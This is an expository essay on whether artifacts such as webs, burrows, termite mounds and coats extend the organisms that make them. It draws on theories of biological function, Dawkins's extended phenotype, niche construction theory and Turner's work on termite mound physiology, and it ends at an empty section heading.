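# Artifacts as extensions of the organisms that make them

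## What it means for an artifact to have a function

In the broadest sense, an artifact is a thing that an organism makes or alters and that does something for a living user. Spider webs, termite mounds and winter coats are all artifacts, and their functions are easy to state. A web catches insects. A termite mound, which in some species stands several meters tall over an underground nest, ventilates the nest and helps keep it from drying out. A coat keeps its wearer warm.

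It is harder to say what makes these answers true. A spider presumably has no plan when it spins, so its intentions can't explain what the web is for. A better explanation is that, over many generations, spiders with good webs ate well and left more young. A similar history could explain the mound's function, but so could its present use, since the termites inside need the air now. The coat seems to get its function from the tailor who meant it to be warm and the person who bought it for warmth. If a theater company had bought it as a costume instead, one might well say that its function had changed.

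Some biologists and philosophers have tried to bring such cases together by treating artifacts as extensions of living things. In 1877 the philosopher Ernst Kapp argued that all technical artifacts are projections of human organs (Brey 2000). Rattasepp, in *The idea of extended organism in 20th century thought*, finds that the more general idea, that a living being does not stop at its skin, came up separately several times over the following century. The best-known related theories in biology are Richard Dawkins's extended phenotype, J. Scott Turner's physiology of animal-built structures, and niche construction theory, which concerns how organisms change their own conditions of selection. These theories agree on less than their similarity suggests.

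Philosophers usually define "artifact" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition, on which an artifact is an object that someone intentionally makes, by modifying materials, to accomplish a purpose. Wood shavings don't qualify because the carver did not mean to produce them. Webs are harder to classify. They have a maker and a purpose, but spinning is instinctive, so we may hesitate to say that the spider intends to make them. (Beavers seem more likely to have intentions.) Requiring intention would make the web and the coat different sorts of thing by definition, but whether they are is the question at issue. Other cases are borderline with or without that requirement. The same article gives the anthropologist Dan Sperber's example of the seedless grape. The grape seems to have lost its reproductive function to human taste, but it still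 helps the vine spread, because people like to eat it and growers propagate the plant without seeds.

### Functions, side effects and failures

A thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular, and the sound is useful to doctors, but only pumping is the heart's function. In the same way, a spider's web collects both flies and dust, but only catching flies is its function.

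A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. One possible reason is that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windshield wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they clear water. Nobody put hearts in animals, but ancestral hearts pumped blood, which kept the ancestors alive to breed and so helped bring today's hearts into existence. The thumping made no such contribution. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) raises a problem for this otherwise sensible account. My heart's goal is supposed to be to pump my blood, but the history only explains the effect of pumping my ancestors' blood. A defender can reply that history settles what hearts in general are for, and that my heart is a heart. That seems right, but it makes the connection between an organ and the animal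 that now depends on it look rather indirect.

Another approach ignores origins and counts as a function any causal role that a part plays in a larger system. This counts too many effects as functions. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini observe that neurons transmit signals and also give off heat, and that a pure causal-role account cannot rank one above the other. Usefulness alone is not enough to make an effect a function either. They imagine someone whose headache sends them to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saved a life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches, because headaches don't regularly do this.

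A thing with a function can malfunction, which means it can fail to perform that function while still having it. A heart that pumps too weakly and a torn spider web are both malfunctioning, but a fallen branch that catches no flies is not, because catching flies isn't its function. A thing's function therefore can't be just what it is doing at the moment, or a broken thing would have no function to fail at. A thing can also be idle or slow down without malfunctioning. A coat hanging in a closet in July is not malfunctioning, and neither is digestion when it slows during hard exercise as blood goes to the muscles, which Dong and Piccinini regard as an appropriate trade-off.

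### Hearts and clocks

Hippocrates is said to have been the first to compare the human body to a machine, in his case a water clock. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that the comparison has outlived so many technologies because organisms and machines both consist of parts with functions. The water clock has a reservoir to supply the water, a container to hold it and markings to show the time, much as the body has a heart to circulate blood and eyes to see with.

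But the parts have their functions for different reasons. The heart keeps the animal alive, and the living animal feeds and repairs the heart. The heart's function is *intrinsic*, meaning that the heart has it because it serves the system to which the heart belongs. Kant similarly described an organism as a thing whose parts are each both means and end for the others. Keeping time does nothing for a clock. The clock's function is *derived*, meaning that the clock has it because of the needs, purposes or history of something else, in this case people who want to know the time. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, likewise says that a knife's maker or user gives it its purpose.

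A cogwheel's function, like that of the clock it belongs to, derives from the people who use the clock, though less directly. The cogwheel helps to move the hands, as the heart helps to keep the body alive, but the movement of the hands matters only to someone who reads the dial.

Knowing whether a thing is alive is not enough to tell whether its functions are intrinsic or derived. Holt points out that organisms cooperate and compete, and that in symbiosis, where different species live in close association, much of what one organism does serves ends outside itself. She argues that such functions are extrinsic (the more common word for "derived") but still differ in kind from those of a clock.

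### The biology behind the view

A gene is a stretch of DNA that passes from parent to offspring and affects how an organism develops or behaves. Alleles are alternative versions of the same gene. An organism's phenotype is all of its observable traits, including behavior. Natural selection occurs when some inherited variants help their carriers survive and breed better than others do, and so become more common over generations. Laland and Sterelny (2006) use beaver dams as an example. On the standard evolutionary explanation, natural selection favored alleles that led beavers to build dams over alleles that did not.

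Homeostasis, a concept from physiology, is the active upkeep of the conditions under which a living system keeps working, such as a steady body temperature. Turner (2026) warns in *On Evolutionary Novelty* against confusing this steadiness with equilibrium. An organism is always running down toward equilibrium with its surroundings, which for an animal means death, and it persists only while it does enough work to offset the decay.

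Philosophers disagree about what functions are. On the selected-effects account, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favored its predecessors. On the organizational account, a part's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining system that also maintains the part. On the goal-contribution account, which Dong and Piccinini defend, a function is a regular contribution to the goals of organisms, which they take to include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On all three accounts, the heart's function is to pump blood. The accounts are much less likely to agree about a newly invented gadget, because it has no predecessors and is not part of anyone's body.

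### Three claims, and who makes them

The view that artifacts extend the organisms that make them combines three claims. The first is that artifacts are continuous with their makers' biology. The second is that artifacts actually have functions, and observers do not merely read functions into them. The third is that those functions come from the makers.

Dawkins made the best-known case for continuity between organisms and their artifacts. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he argued that a gene's effects extend beyond the body. If a gene influences how a spider spins, and the web influences how well copies of that gene do, then the web is as much a part of the gene's phenotype as the spider's legs are. People do not usually classify artifacts this way. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* notes that field guides to birds do not generally picture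 nests, though a nest can be thought of as the extended phenotype of the bird that built it. Turner also argues for continuity, but he starts from what he calls adaptive boundaries, which are surfaces or structures that control the flow of matter and energy between two environments. Cell membranes and earthworm skins are examples, and Turner sees no reason to exclude termite mounds.

Most support for the reality claim comes from philosophers of function. Some metaphysicians oppose it, arguing that people pick out ordinary objects to suit human needs and interests, and that there is no good reason to think reality divides up the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surprisingly large number of theorists deny that ordinary objects exist at all, including artifacts, and others reject artifacts but accept some or all living things. The argument from human interests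 is somewhat weaker for webs than for coats, because the need a web meets is the spider's. A web with a large hole in it catches fewer flies whether or not anyone is looking. Even when a derived function depends on human purposes, people can be wrong about it, as when an archaeologist studying the past mistakes a hide scraper for an ornament.

Of the sources here, Nahas most clearly explains how artifacts derive their functions from organisms. He argues that goals belong in the first place to organisms, as agents that pursue a way of life, and that other things get functions by taking part in activities directed at those goals. An artifact's function therefore presupposes an agent, so an account of agency that starts from artifacts is circular. Nahas is opposing a tradition, represented by Michael Ruse, in which biologists use artifacts as the model for explaining organisms, treating organisms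 as if someone had designed them.

Niche construction theory fits less comfortably with the idea that artifacts are extensions of their makers. Wells (2015), in *The extended phenotype(s)*, writes that the extended phenotype assimilates animal artifacts to their makers' genes, while niche construction theory places them in their makers' environment, where they can exert selection pressure on the makers and their descendants. The theory therefore describes a causal loop between builder and structure, which requires the two to be distinct. Three of its leading proponents, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005), in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, considered counting artifacts as parts of the organism. They saw some merit in the idea but declined it. They thought that Dawkins's picture left out important kinds of feedback and treated adaptation as a one-way process in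 which organisms fit themselves to environments, and that their own approach would suggest more new research.

Niche construction theory does not supply the reality claim either, because much of what it covers has no function. A beaver's dam has a function, but *An introduction to niche construction theory* takes seriously the possibility that the beaver's dung also matters to evolution, even though the dung has no function, or at least none that involves its effects on the pond.

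The three approaches classify the earthworm's effects on its surroundings differently. Worms line their burrows with leaves and also change the chemistry of the soil. Laland and colleagues think that probably only the lining is an adaptation, a trait selected for its effect, but they count both as niche construction because both alter selection pressures. If they are right about the chemistry, it should fall outside Dawkins's extended phenotype, which he meant for effects that help to explain the success of the genes behind them. Turner describes the worms' modification of the soil as extended homeostasis, so he considers it part of the worm's physiology. Further measurements of the soil's chemistry would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about what the soil is biologically.

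Turner rejects the gene-centered view of evolution on which Dawkins's argument rests, and calls the distinction between genotype and phenotype an artifice that supports that view. Niche construction theory is also in some tension with the selected-effects account of function, which *What is the extension of the extended mind?* places at least partly in Dawkins's adaptationist camp. The three-part view is therefore a synthesis that Dawkins, Turner and the niche construction theorists do not jointly hold, and anyone who defends it has to say which parts of each theory they are keeping.

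### How the claims come apart

The strongest version of the continuity claim, that the web is literally part of the spider, implies that the derivation claim is false. If the web were part of the spider, it would serve the system it belongs to by catching flies, much as the heart serves that system by pumping blood. But a derived function is one that a thing gets from something else, and the spider would not be something separate from which the web could get its function.

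In *Extended Anatomy*, McGinn compares an oyster, which grows its shell, with a hermit crab, which scavenges one left behind by a sea snail. The two shells protect their occupants in much the same way, and McGinn sees no point in insisting that only one belongs to the body. He suggests speaking of an "extended body" that includes both. If the crab's shell is part of its body in this sense, the shell has an intrinsic function, even though the crab did not make it. If the shell is only a possession, its function for the crab derives from the crab's need for protection, even though the same shell protected the snail as part of the snail's own body.

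Someone who defends all three claims can't say that artifacts are parts of organisms, at least not the artifacts whose functions are supposed to be derived. "Continuous with" would then mean only that the web depends on the spider's biology and serves it, without being part of the spider. Perhaps the answer varies between artifacts, and a mound that termites rebuild all year is more plausibly part of the colony than a coat is part of its wearer. One could also accept that the functions are derived without accepting continuity at all, since Nahas's argument doesn't require a knife to be part of the cook.

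The crab example shows another ambiguity in the derivation claim, since "the organism" might mean the artifact's maker or its user. A spider normally makes the web it uses, but people usually wear coats made by strangers.

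## How a structure outside the body can be an effect of genes

In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins argues that adaptations ultimately benefit genes, since organisms die in every generation while copies of their genes can last for millions of years. His argument therefore doesn't require a choice between an artifact's maker and its user. He cares less about whether a web belongs to the spider than about whether it affected the spread of an allele.

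The argument starts from what biologists mean by a gene "for" a trait. A gene's most direct effect is usually to specify a protein, and making a leg takes a great many genes, along with food, oxygen and time. In *Not Your Parents' Web of Life*, a review of Dawkins's book, Shalizi explains that a gene "for" long legs is one whose alleles lead to different average leg lengths, given a particular background of other genes and surroundings. The difference might shrink or vanish in other surroundings. Natural selection depends on such differences, because if two alleles have exactly the same effects, neither can spread at the other's expense except by luck.

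These differences can also appear outside the body. Caddisflies are insects whose larvae live in water, and many of the larvae build portable cases by sticking together sand, small stones or bits of leaf with silk. Suppose that larvae with one allele tend to pick dark stones and larvae with another tend to pick light ones. The allele changes a protein, which changes how the nervous system grows and therefore which stones the larva picks. Biologists already count behavior as part of the phenotype, so they would include this choice of stones. Dawkins sees no good reason to exclude the color of the finished case, which is only one step further along. If fish find light cases more easily on a dark stream bed, the allele for dark stones will spread, just as an allele for dark skin would.

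*The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture*, a review of animal construction, describes how genes and development produce cases and nests only indirectly, through the builder's behavior, whereas they produce legs directly. Whether the builder digs, piles or weaves determines the structure's size, shape and strength. This is consistent with Dawkins's argument, since behavior is one of the steps in his chain. But the extra step allows other factors, such as the weather or a shortage of good twigs, to affect the result, so an allele's effect on a nest may be harder to detect than its effect on a wing.

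Beaver dams raise a further problem because several beavers usually work on the same dam. Dawkins compares this to the way many genes in one body affect its height. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, his sketch of an imaginary research center that opens in 2032, the staff study "artefact genetics" with the mathematics of polygenic inheritance, which covers traits that many genes influence. They use the same mathematics whether the genes are in one animal or several. Two beavers with different alleles for dam height might build a dam of middling height, or one allele might mask the other's effect, as a dominant allele does within a body.

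The comparison is weaker on the question of who benefits. The genes in one body usually reproduce together or not at all, whereas a beaver that does little building shares the same dam as its companions and saves energy. Dawkins answers that alleles for high dams will, on average, benefit from high dams. That is plausible for beavers because those that share a dam are mostly a breeding pair and its young, which tend to carry the same alleles. It would be much less plausible if the builders were unrelated.

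### Effects in other animals' bodies

Dawkins then extended the argument to parasites. Hairworms grow inside crickets but have to reach water to breed, and infected crickets tend to jump into ponds and drown. If some hairworm alleles make this more likely, the cricket's jump is part of the hairworm's extended phenotype. The two animals don't always need to be in contact. A cuckoo chick never enters the body of the reed warbler raising it, but it gets the warbler to feed it intensively, so Dawkins counts the feeding as a possible effect of cuckoo genes. He summed up these cases in a "central theorem" that an animal's behavior tends to maximize the survival of the genes for that behavior, whether or not the genes are in that animal's body. Shalizi reads the theorem as advice to look for such genes, not as a claim that they always exist.

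Wells finds both extensions doubtful. He argues that Dawkins's account of parasites leaves out the host's bodily systems, without which no parasite gene could have such an effect. With cuckoos, he thinks it unclear whether the important genes belong to the cuckoo or to its victim. But if genes are "for" a trait only in the sense that they make a difference to it, both sets of genes can be important, since some cuckoos may beg better than others and some warblers may be easier to fool.

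The parasites also show that Dawkins's kind of continuity does not make every effect of an organism's genes part of that organism. A cricket's jump can be an effect of hairworm genes without the cricket's legs becoming parts of the worm. Similarly, a web can be part of the phenotype of a spider's genes without being part of the spider. This part of Dawkins's argument is therefore compatible with the claim that the web's function derives from the spider.

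### A test, with invented numbers

A structure is an extended phenotype only if its builders differ genetically, those genetic differences cause differences in the structure, and the differences in the structure affect how successfully the alleles are passed on.

In a hypothetical population of 2,000 rodents, each animal digs a burrow to escape from snakes. One gene affects burrow length and has two alleles, S (short) and L (long). Every animal carries two copies of the gene, and each L adds 10 cm to the burrow. Half of the animals of each genotype live in hard soil and half in soft soil, where burrows are 20 cm longer. An animal with a 40 cm burrow has a 30% chance of surviving to breed, and every extra 10 cm adds five percentage points.

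| Alleles | Animals | Burrow in hard soil | Burrow in soft soil | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 500 | 40 cm | 60 cm | 175 |
| SL | 1,000 | 50 cm | 70 cm | 400 |
| LL | 500 | 60 cm | 80 cm | 225 |

Biologists measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean burrow here is 60 cm long. Genes put a quarter of the animals 10 cm below the mean and a quarter 10 cm above it, which gives a variance of 50 cm². Soil moves every animal 10 cm one way or the other, which gives 100 cm². Because the soil affects all three types equally, and each type is spread evenly across the soils, the two parts simply add up:

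total variance (150) = genetic variance (50) + environmental variance (100)

Genes account for a third of the variation. At the start, 50% of all copies of the gene are L. The 800 survivors carry 1,600 copies, of which 850 are L, so L has risen to about 53%.

The survivors' burrows are on average 1.9 cm longer than those of the whole starting population. But if the survivors mate at random and their young grow up in the same mixture of soils, the next generation's burrows will be only 0.6 cm longer than the starting population's, about a third as much. The other two-thirds or so of the survivors' advantage came from living in soft soil, which they don't pass on through their genes.

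Changing the example in any of three ways would stop the burrow from helping L spread. If every animal were LL, burrows would still vary with the soil, and animals in soft soil would still survive more often, but no allele would gain from it. If the snakes disappeared and burrow length stopped mattering, the frequency of L would stay at about half. In the third case, which is harder to spot, L also makes the animals stronger, and they survive because of their strength, not their long burrows. A researcher could check for this by assigning animals to one another's burrows at random and seeing whether survival depended on the burrow or the allele.

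For a similar reason, a heron's footprints do not count as an extension of the heron. Alleles that affect the length of its toes also affect the prints it leaves in mud. Long toes may well help the heron walk there, but the prints do not benefit it.

If all the animals moved to soft soil, the genetic share of the variation would rise from a third to 100%, even though each allele would have the same effect as before. The share therefore does not measure how important genes are to burrowing.

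### Crossing two species of burrowing mice

Real burrows are harder to study, partly because all the animals that build a good design may now have the same alleles. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, avoided this problem by crossing two closely related North American species, oldfield mice and deer mice. Oldfield mice, which live in open country in the southeastern United States, dig a long entrance tunnel down to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake enters the burrow, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. Deer mice dig short, simple burrows without an escape tunnel.

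The researchers first measured 30 burrows of wild oldfield mice at eight sites. The burrows' total length averaged 181 cm and didn't differ significantly between sites, even though the soils did. But burrows in siltier soil, which packs more tightly, were shallower. Since soil seemed to have much less influence on length than on depth, the researchers based the genetic work on length.

In the laboratory, researchers put one mouse at a time into a large enclosure with 700 kg of packed sand and left it there for about 46 hours. They then removed the mouse, filled the burrow with polyurethane foam and measured the cast. They tested each mouse three times. The mice had grown up in captivity and had never dug or touched sand, but each species still dug its own kind of burrow. The mice therefore can't have learned the design from their parents or from practice.

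The researchers mated a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse and got 13 hybrids. All 13 dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as their oldfield parent's. The oldfield alleles are therefore apparently dominant, meaning that one copy is enough. The researchers then mated the hybrids with deer mice and tested the 272 offspring. For any given gene, each of these offspring got a deer mouse allele from its deer mouse parent and had an even chance of getting an oldfield allele from its hybrid parent.

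This made it possible to estimate the number of genes involved by counting burrows. If a full-length entrance tunnel required oldfield alleles at three separate places in the genome, one offspring in eight (½ × ½ × ½), or 34 mice, should have dug one, and 36 did. If an escape tunnel required an oldfield allele at only one place, half of the offspring should have dug one, and 46% did. The two traits were only weakly correlated, and many mice dug one kind of tunnel without the other.

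A search of the genome with 526 genetic markers gave the same numbers. Weber and colleagues found three regions, each on a different chromosome, that affected the length of the entrance tunnel. An oldfield allele at any of them added about 3 cm. A fourth region, on another chromosome, affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel, and mice with its oldfield allele were 30% more likely to dig one. None of these regions is a single gene, and each could contain several relevant mutations.

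The three genetic regions linked to tunnel length together explained about 15% of the variation in entrance tunnels. The same mouse can dig quite different tunnels from one trial to the next, and earlier work suggested that only about 24% of the variation in burrow length was genetic. The three regions may therefore explain more than half of the genetic variation, although mapping studies with a few hundred animals tend to overestimate the effects they find.

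The crosses are good evidence that genetic differences between builders can change what they build. They are weaker evidence that the burrows helped the alleles to spread, because the researchers did not track which mice survived. Weber and colleagues point out that all the oldfield alleles they found made burrows longer or added a tunnel, as expected if natural selection had favored complex burrows. But the effects of four regions would all go in the same direction about one time in eight by chance, and some agreement was likely anyway because the researchers chose the two species for the difference in their burrows. The escape tunnel's obvious use against snakes makes selection plausible, but a direct test would compare the survival of mice with and without escape tunnels.

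The alleles may also have other effects. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, found that oldfield mice start digging at a younger age than deer mice. In hybrids of the two species, an allele linked to the length of adult tunnels also affected when a mouse dug its first burrow. If that allele spread, it might have been because early burrows kept young mice safer, and the longer adult tunnel might be partly a side effect.

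### Why an architect's building doesn't count

In 2004 the journal *Biology and Philosophy* published commentaries on the extended phenotype by Kevin Laland, J. Scott Turner and Eva Jablonka. All three wanted to go beyond Dawkins's version of the idea. Laland argued for niche construction, and Turner for treating structures as part of their builders' physiology. Jablonka's paper, *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004), proposed starting from traits that vary and are passed on, regardless of what keeps them stable from one generation to the next. In his reply, "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended", Dawkins restricted the term to effects that are "candidate adaptations" for the benefit of the alleles responsible for variations in them. Because the adaptation need only be a candidate, a biologist can call a burrow an extended phenotype before anyone has shown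 that selection favored it, as long as there are alleles that could benefit.

People often asked Dawkins whether a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype, as a dam is part of a beaver's. He said no, because the design of a building doesn't make the architect's alleles any more or less likely to spread.

Genes could still have some influence on the building. Suppose that certain alleles give people a slight preference for tall windows, so that architects who carry them design houses with taller windows. Genetic differences between architects would then cause differences between buildings, but good windows would not make the alleles more common. For that to happen, carriers would have to leave more descendants than other people, generation after generation, because of the windows. A successful architect may be able to afford more children, but that success probably has more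 to do with training, clients and fashion, and people other than the architect usually live in the house.

So Dawkins excludes buildings because of what affects human reproduction, and his rule could in principle admit a human artifact that affected the right alleles. He also treats some animal tools as cultural. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, researchers who study how chimpanzees and sea otters make and use tools work on "memetics", the study of ideas and habits that spread by imitation.

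Dawkins says his argument covers webs and dams but not houses. It probably doesn't cover most coats either. This is a problem for the view that artifacts in general are extensions of their makers. Anyone who thinks a coat is continuous with human biology needs a different reason, such as the physiological work the coat does.

### Are genes the only things that can have extended effects?

Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison raised a more basic objection in *The Extended Replicator* (1996). Dawkins calls genes replicators, meaning things that get copied and whose nature affects how often they get copied. Sterelny and his co-authors argued that genes are only one of many causes of an organism's development, and that no simple causal difference separates them from the rest. A chick needs a warm nest as much as it needs its genes. They thought that genes, unlike most other causes, represent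 the traits they help to produce. But they argued that some other things do this too, and so are also replicators.

The biologist Patrick Bateson had made a similar point as a joke, saying that by Dawkins's reasoning a bird might be a nest's way of making another nest. Dawkins replied in *The Extended Phenotype* that nests don't pass on their changes. If a bird happens to use a pine needle where its species normally uses grass, its young will not use pine needles in their own nests, but they may if a mutation made the bird prefer pine needles.

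This is a good reply for nests that birds build from scratch, but some burrows last for generations. If a badger digs an extra chamber in its family's burrow, its grandchildren may sleep there. Dawkins could say that the burrow has lasted without being copied, since there is still only one of it. That seems right, but learned building techniques do get copied, usually with more errors than genes. Shalizi notes that natural selection can work with less accurate copying when it is stronger, so whether anything besides genes is copied accurately enough to evolve this way is a question for research. If Sterelny and his co-authors are right, more things have extended phenotypes than Dawkins thought, but the oldfield mouse's escape tunnel would still be an effect of the mouse's genes.

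### One burrow, many genes

Wells objects that a structure affects selection on many genes besides the ones that helped to produce it. A mouse with a deep, safe burrow may need thick fur or fast legs less. If so, the burrow changes selection on genes for fur and running, which may have nothing to do with digging. Dawkins traces how a digging allele affects the burrow and how the burrow then affects the success of that same allele. Wells thinks the feedback on other genes fits better with niche construction theory, which treats the burrow as part of the mouse's environment.

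Dawkins's defenders can answer that parts of the body also alter selection on other genes. Longer legs change what kind of heart and hips an animal needs, so they affect selection on genes that have no effect on legs. Biologists still count legs as part of the phenotype. On the gene-centered view, an allele's environment includes the other genes in the population, and it can also include the structures those genes lead to. Laland, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, one leading advocate of niche construction theory and four skeptics, wrote an unusual joint paper. Both sides agreed that niche construction happens, but the skeptics saw no reason it should be a problem for standard evolutionary theory.

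This answer defends the claim that a burrow can be an extended phenotype, but it doesn't show that following one allele at a time is the best way to understand how burrows affect evolution. Wells may be right about that, depending partly on how large the wider effects are. Wolff, Wierucka and colleagues (2021), in *Building behavior does not drive rates of phenotypic evolution in spiders*, looked for such effects in spiders, a very large group in which some species build webs or other structures and others don't. If building strongly changed selection on the rest of the animal, one might expect the bodies of builders and non-builders to have evolved at different rates. They found that building explained little of the variation in these rates, and concluded that selection mostly acts directly on spiders' bodies. But they measured the evolution of body form, and webs could still have changed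 selection on a spider's venom or sense of touch.

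## How a built structure can work as an organ

While Dawkins asks how a structure affects the spread of alleles, the physiologist J. Scott Turner asks what it does. Physiologists see a lung as something that takes in oxygen and gets rid of carbon dioxide. If a mound of soil does this for the termites living beneath it, Turner considers it an organ too, even if nobody has found an allele for mound-building.

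### Leaks and pumps

A cell living in a pond is saltier than the water around it, so water seeps in through its membrane. The cell has to spend energy to get rid of this water, much as the crew of a leaking boat has to pump water out as fast as it comes in to stay afloat.

In *On Evolutionary Novelty*, Turner calls a leak of this kind a thermodynamically favored flux, a flux being a flow of matter or energy. It runs downhill, from where something is plentiful to where it is scarce, or from hot to cold. The pumping is a physiological flux. It runs uphill, so the organism has to pay for it with energy from its food. Conditions inside stay steady when the two flows match:

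water pumped out per hour = water leaking in per hour

In a desert the problem is reversed, because an animal there loses water to the air and has to work to replace it.

An adaptive boundary manages both leaking and pumping. A cell membrane slows the leaking of salts because they can't easily pass through it, and it also contains proteins that pump salts across. A less leaky membrane reduces the pumping needed, but it can't be completely sealed because the cell still has to take in food and oxygen.

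An organism changes its surroundings simply by staying alive, because matter and energy are conserved. Laland, Odling-Smee and Turner (2014), in *The role of internal and external constructive processes in evolution*, point out that an animal can't concentrate sodium in its body without leaving less sodium outside. Similarly, most of the energy in a mouse's food ends up as heat, which warms the burrow. These changes are often too small to notice.

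Turner draws a stronger conclusion. He argues from conservation of mass that keeping conditions steady inside a boundary "necessarily imposes homeostasis on the other side as well". This doesn't follow, because conservation of mass guarantees only that the other side will change, not that anything will hold it steady. A person shut in an airtight room, for example, can keep the oxygen in their blood fairly steady for some time while the oxygen in the room keeps falling. In the 2014 paper, Turner and his co-authors are more careful, and accept that only some of the changes organisms make to their surroundings are regulated.

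Steadiness alone doesn't show regulation either. A deep cave stays at nearly the same temperature all year, and nothing regulates it. To show that an organism regulates its surroundings, one has to disturb them and see whether the organism responds in a way that tends to undo the disturbance. Laland and his co-authors add W. Ross Ashby's principle from cybernetics that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are states it must cope with. An animal that can only add water to its nest might cope with a drought but can't counteract a flood.

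Turner argues that an organism can save energy by regulating conditions outside its body. Outdoor conditions may change quickly and unpredictably, and the organism's pumps have to keep up. If the organism puts a second boundary around the first, conditions at the inner one are steadier. Lungs already work this way. The air in them is outside the body, because it connects to the atmosphere without crossing any tissue. Oxygen enters the blood through delicate membranes, and the airways and the control of breathing keep the air at those membranes much steadier than it would be if they were on the skin. In Turner's view, a wall of soil can do the same job.

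### Soil in place of a kidney

Earthworms descend from freshwater worms and still have organs suited to fresh water. Their nephridia, which serve as kidneys, produce a lot of dilute urine. This is useful in a pond, where an animal has to get rid of water, but wasteful on land. After the ancestors of mammals moved onto land, their kidneys gradually evolved to save far more water than a fish's can. According to Laland and colleagues, earthworms instead kept their freshwater organs and changed the soil.

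Worm tunnels help rain soak into the ground. The worms also mulch the soil, which reduces the proportion of clay. Clay holds water tightly, so the worms can draw water out of the soil more easily when there is less of it. Worked soil is also looser, so it lets air through, and its temperature changes less over the day. Together, these changes let the worms live in a field even though they have the water balance of a pond worm.

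A mammal's kidney reduces water loss, whereas the reworked soil increases the supply, but either can keep an animal from drying out. The soil therefore does work that a better kidney would otherwise have to do. The comparison is weaker for regulation. A mammal that is short of water makes less urine, but better drainage and less clay are lasting improvements, not responses to a dry week. Turner uses earthworm soil as an example of extended homeostasis, but showing this would require evidence that worms dig or mulch differently as the soil dries, and that this brings the moisture back.

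Calling soil an organ also raises the problem of whose organ it is. A kidney belongs to one animal, but a single worm makes little difference to a field, and Turner himself writes about what populations of earthworms do. A worm that hardly digs can live in soil its neighbors have improved. If the soil is an organ, many separate animals share it, including worms that hatch after the worms that improved it have died.

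### Inside a *Macrotermes* mound

Termites are a better example, partly because they constantly rebuild their mounds. Turner's main example is *Macrotermes michaelseni*, a species common in the savannas of southern Africa. *Architecture and morphogenesis in the mound of Macrotermes michaelseni* (Turner, 2000) describes its mounds in northern Namibia. Each has a cone topped by a thin spire, which leans north toward the midday sun, and a surrounding apron of soil that has washed off the sides. A wide chimney runs up the middle from the nest to the top of the spire. Other passages connect it to a layer of thin-walled tunnels just under the surface.

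Almost all the termites live below the mound, in a round nest about two meters across, as Turner explains in the *Natural History* magazine article *A Superorganism's Fuzzy Boundaries* (2002). The nest also contains a fungus farm. Workers swallow grass, bark and dead wood and excrete the material almost undigested in the nest. A fungus called *Termitomyces*, which grows on structures called combs that the workers build for it, then breaks the material down into something the termites can eat.

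In the magazine article, Turner estimates that a couple of million termites use about as much oxygen as a large rabbit, and that the fungus and soil microbes raise the total to that of a cow. In 2026 he put the colony's metabolic rate in the tens of watts. A resting cow uses several hundred watts, so that figure is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a cow.

Other estimates also vary widely. Martin Lüscher, a Swiss scientist who studied termite mounds in the 1950s, estimated that a colony of two million termites needs 240 liters of oxygen a day. The review *Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) repeats this figure. Organisms get about 20 kilojoules of energy from each liter of oxygen, so the colony would use about 55 watts.

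Darlington, Zimmerman and colleagues (1997), in *Production of metabolic gases by nests of the termite Macrotermes jeanneli*, measured the gas output of whole nests in Kenya, which was possible because this species releases all its waste gas through a single opening. Large nests gave off 800 to 1,500 liters of carbon dioxide a day. If the colony produces about as much carbon dioxide as it uses oxygen, that corresponds to a metabolic rate of roughly 185 to 350 watts. Some nests gave off more carbon dioxide than their termites and fungus could account for, and the researchers thought the excess probably came from tree roots and other soil organisms. A rate of tens of watts may therefore be right for a modest colony, while a very large colony's rate could approach that of a cow.

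### Oxygen in, oxygen used

Turner found that nest air was about 19% oxygen, compared with 21% outside. The difference depends on how fast the colony uses oxygen and how fast fresh air replaces the air in the nest:

oxygen used per day = air exchanged per day × (oxygen fraction outside − oxygen fraction in the nest)

Given Lüscher's 240 liters and Turner's difference of two percentage points, the nest needs 240 ÷ 0.02 = 12,000 liters of fresh air a day. That is about eight liters a minute, or roughly what a resting person breathes.

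Suppose the colony grows until it uses twice as much oxygen, but the mound stays the same. The difference then doubles, and the oxygen in the nest falls to 17%. It will stay there as long as neither the colony nor the airflow changes, even without regulation. If the termites do regulate oxygen, they should respond to the drop by changing the mound until it lets in about 24,000 liters of air a day, which would bring the nest back to 19%.

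Turner thinks termites do something like this, but he has described it in two ways. In 2002 he wrote that when the nest gets too stuffy, workers carry soil upward faster, and the mound grows taller and reaches stronger winds, which ventilate the nest better. In the 2014 paper and again in 2026, he described termites as responding mainly to sudden changes. They tolerate a wide range of steady conditions, but a gust or a rapid change in carbon dioxide disturbs them, and they build barriers that slow the air. The barriers also reduce ventilation, so the mound is a compromise between fresh air and still air.

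The first kind of control corrects the amount of oxygen, while the second corrects how suddenly the air changes and by itself would do nothing about air that slowly got worse. Turner may believe that both happen, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

A termite does not need to know what the mound is for to build or repair it. *Semiotics of a Superorganism* (Turner, 2016) describes water and wind as the most important cues for building, along with signals that pass between termites, sometimes through the structure itself. If one worker drops a bit of wet soil, others are more likely to add to it. Workers that follow such cues can close a hole together even though none of them has a plan of the mound.

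### Carrying water

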